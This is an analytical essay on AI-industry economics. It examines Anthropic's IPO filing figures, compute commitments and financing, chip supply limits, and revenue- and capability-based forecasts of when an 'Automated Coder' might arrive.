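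Anthropic calls the ratio of revenue to compute cost "compute efficiency". It differs from gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which exclude research. The third quarter's ratio of 1.72 means that 42% of revenue remained after paying for all compute, including research. If half of that compute served customers (an assumption, since no split is public), inference cost 29% of revenue, and gross margin could be as high as 71%, before other costs of serving customers. In 2025, Anthropic's reported gross margin was 40%, because inference cost $2.7 billion against $4.5 billion in revenue, but revenue was only 0.66 times total compute spending.

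### Do the sales pay for themselves?

Critics of the AI companies doubt that their revenue is good evidence of demand. A company that charges $1 for a service that costs $1.50 to provide can grow very quickly, but its sales mainly show that customers will buy the service below cost, and it can sustain its computing budget only while investors cover its losses. Critics worry more when those investors are also its suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, described the accounts of one leading developer as "dominated by payments to a company that also owns part of it."

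The filing is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic does not subsidize inference overall. Even if Anthropic had used every chip in the third quarter to serve customers, its revenue would have exceeded its compute bill by $7 billion. Its prices therefore cover the cost of inference on average, though particular products, such as subscriptions for heavy users, could still lose money.

A critic can reply that research isn't optional, because customers would leave for a rival's better model if Anthropic stopped training new ones. The operating result is therefore a better measure, since it also counts research, staff and sales costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, its only profitable quarter of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Over nine months it lost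 $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of sales.

The third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that the company's own adjusted figure, which also leaves out stock-based pay, is a profit equal to 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. Stock-based pay is a cost to shareholders, so this figure somewhat overstates profit, but it reflects the cash available for compute better than the operating loss does. In 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed by 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*.

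Headlines about the filing often gave a far larger number, the net loss. It was $104 billion for the first nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money by selling convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes the noteholders are worth more, and it has to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, and concludes that Anthropic is profitable. That conclusion is too strong for the third quarter, but the net loss is clearly the wrong number for judging whether customers pay enough.

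Customer concentration is a more serious concern. Two customers that the filing doesn't name each provided 12% of revenue in 2025. According to 程, some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also offer rival models, and many of Anthropic's other large customers have no long-term contracts either. The customer base has since broadened, and about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over the year to September 2026. Customers from a year earlier had also increased their spending about ninefold. The broader base makes losing any one customer less dangerous, but much of the revenue comes from recent spending increases that customers could reverse.

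Anthropic can't cut its compute bill as easily. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and some contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use, as EconoTimes reports. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with customers who "can walk at any time". The total is less alarming once spread over time:

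| Period | Committed spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| Nearly all in 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

Some of this may never fall due. According to 吕, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the previous version of the filing came with termination rights or with conditions such as partners obtaining financing.

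If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at October's run rate of $81 billion, the next year's compute commitments would take 87% of it, and the company would have to pay most of its staff and other costs from savings. It could do so for a while, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But the commitments rise to $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, its share in the third quarter, Anthropic would then need revenue of about $200 billion a year, two and a half times October's run rate. Revenue would reach that level in about one year at the slower growth rate since July, but if it stagnated for several years, Anthropic couldn't pay its bills from sales.

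### Outside financing

Whether F can keep growing is a separate question from whether customers pay enough. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Its main evidence is that Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders then committed nearly $50 billion of debt for the equipment and buildings. Lenders agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

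In the largest deal, a company created solely for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can also recover money from the chips if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Lenders have also put about $15.2 billion into five data centres, and Google has promised support if the company that rents them stops paying.

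Under this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't need $35 billion upfront to get the chips. It pays for them over five years from revenue it expects to earn. The deals are good evidence that investors will finance compute when Broadcom or Google backs the debt. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic's own credit, because only $4.5 billion, about 9% of the total, lacks that backing.

Shareholders have been willing to provide more. Anthropic's share offering on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI may be finding it harder to raise money. 吕 relays market reports that the company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

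The cloud companies have less spare cash than they did. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In June 2026 it projected that these companies' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, issue shares or draw down savings to keep building at the same pace. Google, which provides part of the support behind Anthropic's debt, is one of the five and so is under more financial pressure itself.

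Some of the financing is also circular, meaning that a supplier invests in a customer that has agreed to buy its products. In April 2026, for example, Amazon committed up to $25 billion of new equity to Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. The money that Amazon invests and then receives back counts as revenue for Amazon and adds to F for Anthropic, but it doesn't count as Anthropic's revenue. Such deals therefore inflate Anthropic's sales only indirectly, if cheap capital lets it charge less. Amazon's new equity also covers at most a quarter of the promised spending, so most of the money must come from customers or other investors.

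The greater danger is that several sources of money could fail together. If investors lost confidence in AI, Anthropic's shares would fall, its suppliers would have less money to invest in it, and lenders would charge its data-centre partners more. Anthropic warns in its filing that tighter financing could delay or shrink the capacity its partners are building, or raise its price. Epoch AI is probably right about the next year or so, given how much cash Anthropic holds, but its argument is much less secure for the commitments that fall between 2027 and 2030.

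### The supply of chips

Money can't buy chips that nobody has made. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the two had used 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. To show how long this can last, it assumed that they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is then

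share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

which gives about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. The limit could come sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate too, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years. Google, Meta and other developers want chips as well, so the room for growth may run out before then.

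From that point, the leading companies' compute could grow only about as fast as chip production, however quickly their revenue rose. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling compute every year would require roughly tripling the world's spending on it every year. Epoch AI considers spending of $1 trillion plausible in 2027, which would have to rise to $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, around 9% of the world's current output. It concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Without that acceleration, it still doesn't expect progress to stop, because the stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stayed flat.

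Chip production depends on a few difficult steps. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Output can still rise sharply when manufacturers expand or switch to better designs. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

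A chip shortage would probably limit training before it limited revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. If that gap persists, companies could keep adding many customers even after their training runs began to grow more slowly.

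## From revenue to forecasts of capability and economic impact

Revenue extrapolation is the most direct way to turn revenue into a forecast of transformative AI. The forecaster extends the trend until it reaches a level that supposedly marks the transformation. A simple version appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group took the revenue of the leading AI companies as about $20 billion in December 2025, growing 4.1× a year, and worked out when it would reach $100 trillion, close to the whole of today's world output:

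t = ln($100 trillion ÷ $20 billion) ÷ ln 4.1 = 8.52 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 6 years

This puts the date around the end of 2031. The authors admitted that "there's something silly about this", since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. They gave the method some weight anyway, because AI could in principle do any kind of work and so might be the exception.

The starting figure has little effect on the projected date. Using actual revenue at the end of 2025, about $30 billion, brings the date forward by only three months. The growth rate has a much larger effect, as restarting the projection from the August 2026 figure of $105 billion shows.

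| Yearly growth from August 2026 | Revenue in August 2030 | Reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | $30 trillion | mid-2031 |
| 3× | $8.5 trillion | late 2032 |
| 2× | $1.7 trillion | mid-2036 |
| 3×, 2×, 1.5×, then 1.25× | $1.2 trillion | about 2050 |

The slowdown in the last row is hypothetical but close to what usually happens. Data from the investor ICONIQ, quoted in the forum discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, show that fast-growing software companies' growth rates fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If revenue starts out growing 3× a year and slows at that rate, it reaches $0.9 trillion to $1.6 trillion in August 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic have not followed this pattern so far, since their combined revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024 and faster still in early 2026.

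The endpoint of the revenue trend is also doubtful. World output normally grows by 3% or 4% a year, and AI revenue can't keep tripling every year for long while that continues. You and Bye calculate that growth of 3× a year would bring AI revenue to the size of the world economy in about six years, which they say isn't a reasonable forecast. They use the calculation to show that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy. They think an industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would already have a dramatic effect.

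A forecaster can choose a lower threshold, but then has to guess how much of AI's value its developers capture. Suppose AI could do $20 trillion of office work a year and its developers kept 10% of that. The threshold would be $2 trillion, and revenue growing 3× a year would reach it in spring 2029. If developers kept 30%, the threshold would be $6 trillion, and revenue would reach it a year later.

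### Revenue or benchmarks?

The December post started an online argument about whether its authors had trusted revenue too little. One commenter thought revenue was better to extrapolate than benchmark scores because companies can't game it as easily and it offers a clearer threshold for economic transformation. By that threshold, AI has transformed the economy when AI revenue is about as large as GDP.

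Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, disagreed on both the threshold and the trend. Lifland thought the length of coding tasks AI can complete gave about as clear a threshold as revenue, though both were very uncertain. Extrapolating OpenAI's revenue also gives a different date from extrapolating that of the chipmaker Nvidia. The main problem is that start-ups normally slow down as they grow, so a straight line on a log scale is a bad default. A forecaster who assumes a slowdown needs a reason to choose its size. Data on past start-ups can't provide one, because none grew to the size of the world economy, and on their record AI never would either. Lifland concluded that forecasting from revenue still requires thinking about capabilities.

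Another participant accepted that growth normally slows and argued that this makes persistent growth informative. Most companies find one successful product and then improve it slowly. If an AI company keeps more than doubling its revenue at around $100 billion, it must be releasing new products that customers value, which suggests that its models are becoming useful for more kinds of work. This seems the best of the three arguments, because it doesn't depend on an endpoint and could be shown to be wrong within a year or two. The evidence so far supports it, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $100 billion by August 2026 and then kept growing at 2–3× a year, despite the slowdown.

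### The AI Futures Project's 2026 method

The group returned to revenue in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), linking it to capability. The milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. They estimated that the best score was then 161 and rising by 15 points a year.

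They first fit revenue as an exponential function of the ECI. Up to then, revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) ÷ 15)

Here R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and score, and R is revenue at a later score E. Next they guess the revenue R* that the leading AI company would have when the Automated Coder had just arrived. Rearranging the formula gives the number of points still to go:

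gap = 15 × log₁₀(R* ÷ R₀)

Finally, they use their wider model to forecast when the ECI will reach that level. This makes the method more flexible than extrapolating revenue over time. If data-centre construction slows, the ECI rises more slowly and the revenue forecast falls. If AI speeds up AI research, the ECI and forecast revenue both rise faster.

For example, if the threshold is $1 trillion and the starting point is the $65 billion that Anthropic had reached by the end of July, the gap is 15 × log₁₀(15.4), or about 18 points. Closing it takes 1.2 years at 15 points a year, which puts the Automated Coder in October 2027. Every tenfold increase in the threshold adds a year, so a $10 trillion threshold gives October 2028. The threshold is a matter of judgement, because no company has yet had an Automated Coder. As a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected, a company can sell far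 more of its models' work without getting much closer to AI that needs no human coders.

If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the ECI rises 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold a year. The authors didn't expect this to last and used 5–7× as their median for the current annual rate. They distrusted the fitted curve because revenue also depends on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers and on the margin it earns there, and because, even with those fixed, revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI. At 5–7× a year, revenue would reach the same $1 trillion in 1.4 to 1.7 years, between the end of 2027 and spring 2028.

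The group compares this with two other methods. One extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This method's weakness is that nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

The other method, which the AI Futures Project prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, puts uplift at 2× today and at 20× for the Automated Coder, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Today's uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found 1.04× to 1.2×, which is probably an underestimate because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of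 4× in an internal survey.

Each author weights the three methods separately, and uplift gets the most weight. Kokotajlo gives it 49.9%, according to figures from the model's website that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog. Uplift alone gives a median of October 2027 for the Automated Coder, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserves only modest weight because the methods share one forecast of how fast capability grows, and an error in it would move all three dates together. They differ in how they decide what level of capability an Automated Coder needs. The same people also chose the uncertain inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views. Those views had changed a good deal, with Kokotajlo's median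 moving from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The dates also depend on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

### Late 2026 as a test

The relation between revenue and the ECI soon faced a hard test. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. Starting from a score of 161 and revenue of $65 billion, the formula gives these run rates for the leading company:

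| Revenue growth per 15 ECI points | At a score of 169 | At a score of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | $222bn | $478bn |
| 7× | $184bn | $351bn |
| 5× | $153bn | $262bn |

Anthropic's actual run rate on 31 October was $81 billion. Fable 5.2 came out nine days later, so it is fairer to compare this figure with the predictions for a score of 169, but even the lowest of those is nearly twice the actual run rate.

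Lag could explain much of this. If capability rises steadily, the fitted curve already includes any constant delay between a better model and the revenue it earns. But when scores jump well above trend, as they did in autumn 2026, revenue temporarily falls behind. A run rate of $81 billion corresponds to a score of about 162 or 163, which the old trend reaches five months before 169. Customers could easily need that long to adopt a better model, as many did with Claude Code.

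Limited capacity is a weaker explanation. Anthropic did pay extra for short-term compute in the third quarter, so capacity was probably tight. But companies that can't serve all their customers normally raise prices, and Anthropic cut its prices that quarter. OpenAI's revenue growth also sped up over the same months.

The relation may be wrong. Two quantities that both grow steadily will fit each other closely even if neither affects the other, so the good fit before 2026 was weak evidence. The slope also depends on the company, as Lifland had warned. A slope of tenfold per 15 points matches Anthropic's revenue, but the revenue of the largest developer grew 4.3× a year, from OpenAI's $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 to Anthropic's $81 billion in October 2026. At that rate, going from $65 billion to $1 trillion would take nearly two years.

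Lag and an overly steep slope probably both contributed, and data from 2027 should help separate them. If lag was the main cause, Anthropic's growth should speed up in the first half of the year even if the ECI barely changes, and its run rate should pass $200 billion. If growth stays near 2.4× a year, capability is a much weaker predictor of revenue than the authors assumed.

### Progress and diffusion

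This test relies on You and Bye's distinction between two sources of revenue growth. One is progress, where models become able to do new things, and the other is diffusion, where an existing capability spreads to more users and uses. An accounting firm that starts using a year-old model adds to an AI company's revenue through diffusion, while a firm that hands over its audits because a new model can do them for the first time adds to it through progress.

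Diffusion slows markedly after a few years, once most likely customers have signed up, but growth from AI progress can continue as long as the progress does. You and Bye think the outcome depends on whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of diffusion. If it does, a model that could run large projects or do most office work would set off another burst like the one coding agents caused in 2026. Otherwise, customers' overall demand for AI becomes saturated, and better models then mostly replace older ones at similar prices.

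AI revenue could grow a lot through diffusion alone. You and Bye argue that if combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stops completely, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. This is a serious problem for treating a given level of revenue as a sign of a particular capability. A run rate of $1 trillion in late 2027 would almost certainly require much better models, but the same figure in 2033 could come from models not much better than those of 2027. The speed of revenue growth is therefore better evidence of capability than the level of revenue.

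Revenue totals alone aren't enough to tell whether growth came from better models or wider use. Anthropic's growth came from both new customers and existing ones, who had sharply raised their spending. The existing customers may have given better models harder work, or rolled out the same coding tool to more of their staff.

### Does the spending produce results?

Both explanations depend on customers benefiting from the AI they buy. Sceptics suspect that many companies buy AI because their competitors do, or because managers have told staff to use it, and that spending is higher than the results so far justify.

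The best evidence for this comes from software, where AI companies have some of their keenest customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't keep pace with coding activity either. Customers who pay by usage are billed for the activity, so revenue can grow much faster than the amount of finished software.

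A gap of this kind doesn't have to mean waste. METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula to show how a large increase in code becomes a smaller increase in research output. If researchers spend a share β of their time on coding, AI multiplies their code by M, and the rest of their work goes no faster, then

output multiplier = M^β

With eight times the code and half of working time spent on coding, output rises by √8, or about 2.8×. The same formula fits the software figures if coding is about a quarter of the work of releasing a product, since 2.8^0.25 is about 1.3. That share is plausible because someone still has to decide what to build, then test and approve it.

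AI spending is worthwhile if it adds more value than it costs. Suppose a software team costs $10 million a year and its output is worth the same amount. If AI raises that output by 30%, the increase is worth $3 million, so the customer gains if the AI bill is $1 million and loses if it is $5 million. A customer can overpay for a few quarters but is unlikely to do so for years, which is a reason to trust sustained revenue more than a recent surge.

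The effect on output may also be growing. Epoch AI studied the public code repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using language models to estimate how long each day's work would have taken an engineer without AI. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the shares of contributors' working days in the study's two high-output categories rose from 7.3% to 25.1% and from 1.0% to 8.2%. Epoch AI calls the results suggestive because the models' estimates are noisy and there is no comparison group. The contributors are also building an AI coding tool, so they probably use such tools better than most.

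### What revenue misses

Revenue can also understate how much AI benefits people. People may get a lot from a chatbot they use for free. Epoch AI notes that its early revenue estimates left out any improvement that AI summaries brought to Google Search.

Revenue also leaves out models that companies use only internally, a more serious omission when forecasting the Automated Coder, which is defined in terms of AI companies' own engineers. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff had the Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. During that time, the model could speed up Anthropic's work without earning anything from customers. An Automated Coder might stay internal for longer, because its developer could gain more by using scarce compute for its own research than for serving customers. Revenue growth might then be unusually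 slow when the milestone arrived.

Competition can also keep revenue low even when models are capable. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, partly because they offer open models that anyone can download and run, which keeps prices low. Yet the group's comparisons put the best Chinese models only four to seven months behind the leaders on the ECI. If revenue depended only on capability and rose tenfold with every 15 ECI points, a company that far behind would earn a quarter to a half as much as the leader. The six firms together earn much less than that. Customers seem to pay a large premium for the best model, so a developer's revenue depends heavily on its lead over its rivals. If cheap open models caught up, the leaders' revenue could stagnate while AI kept improving and spreading.
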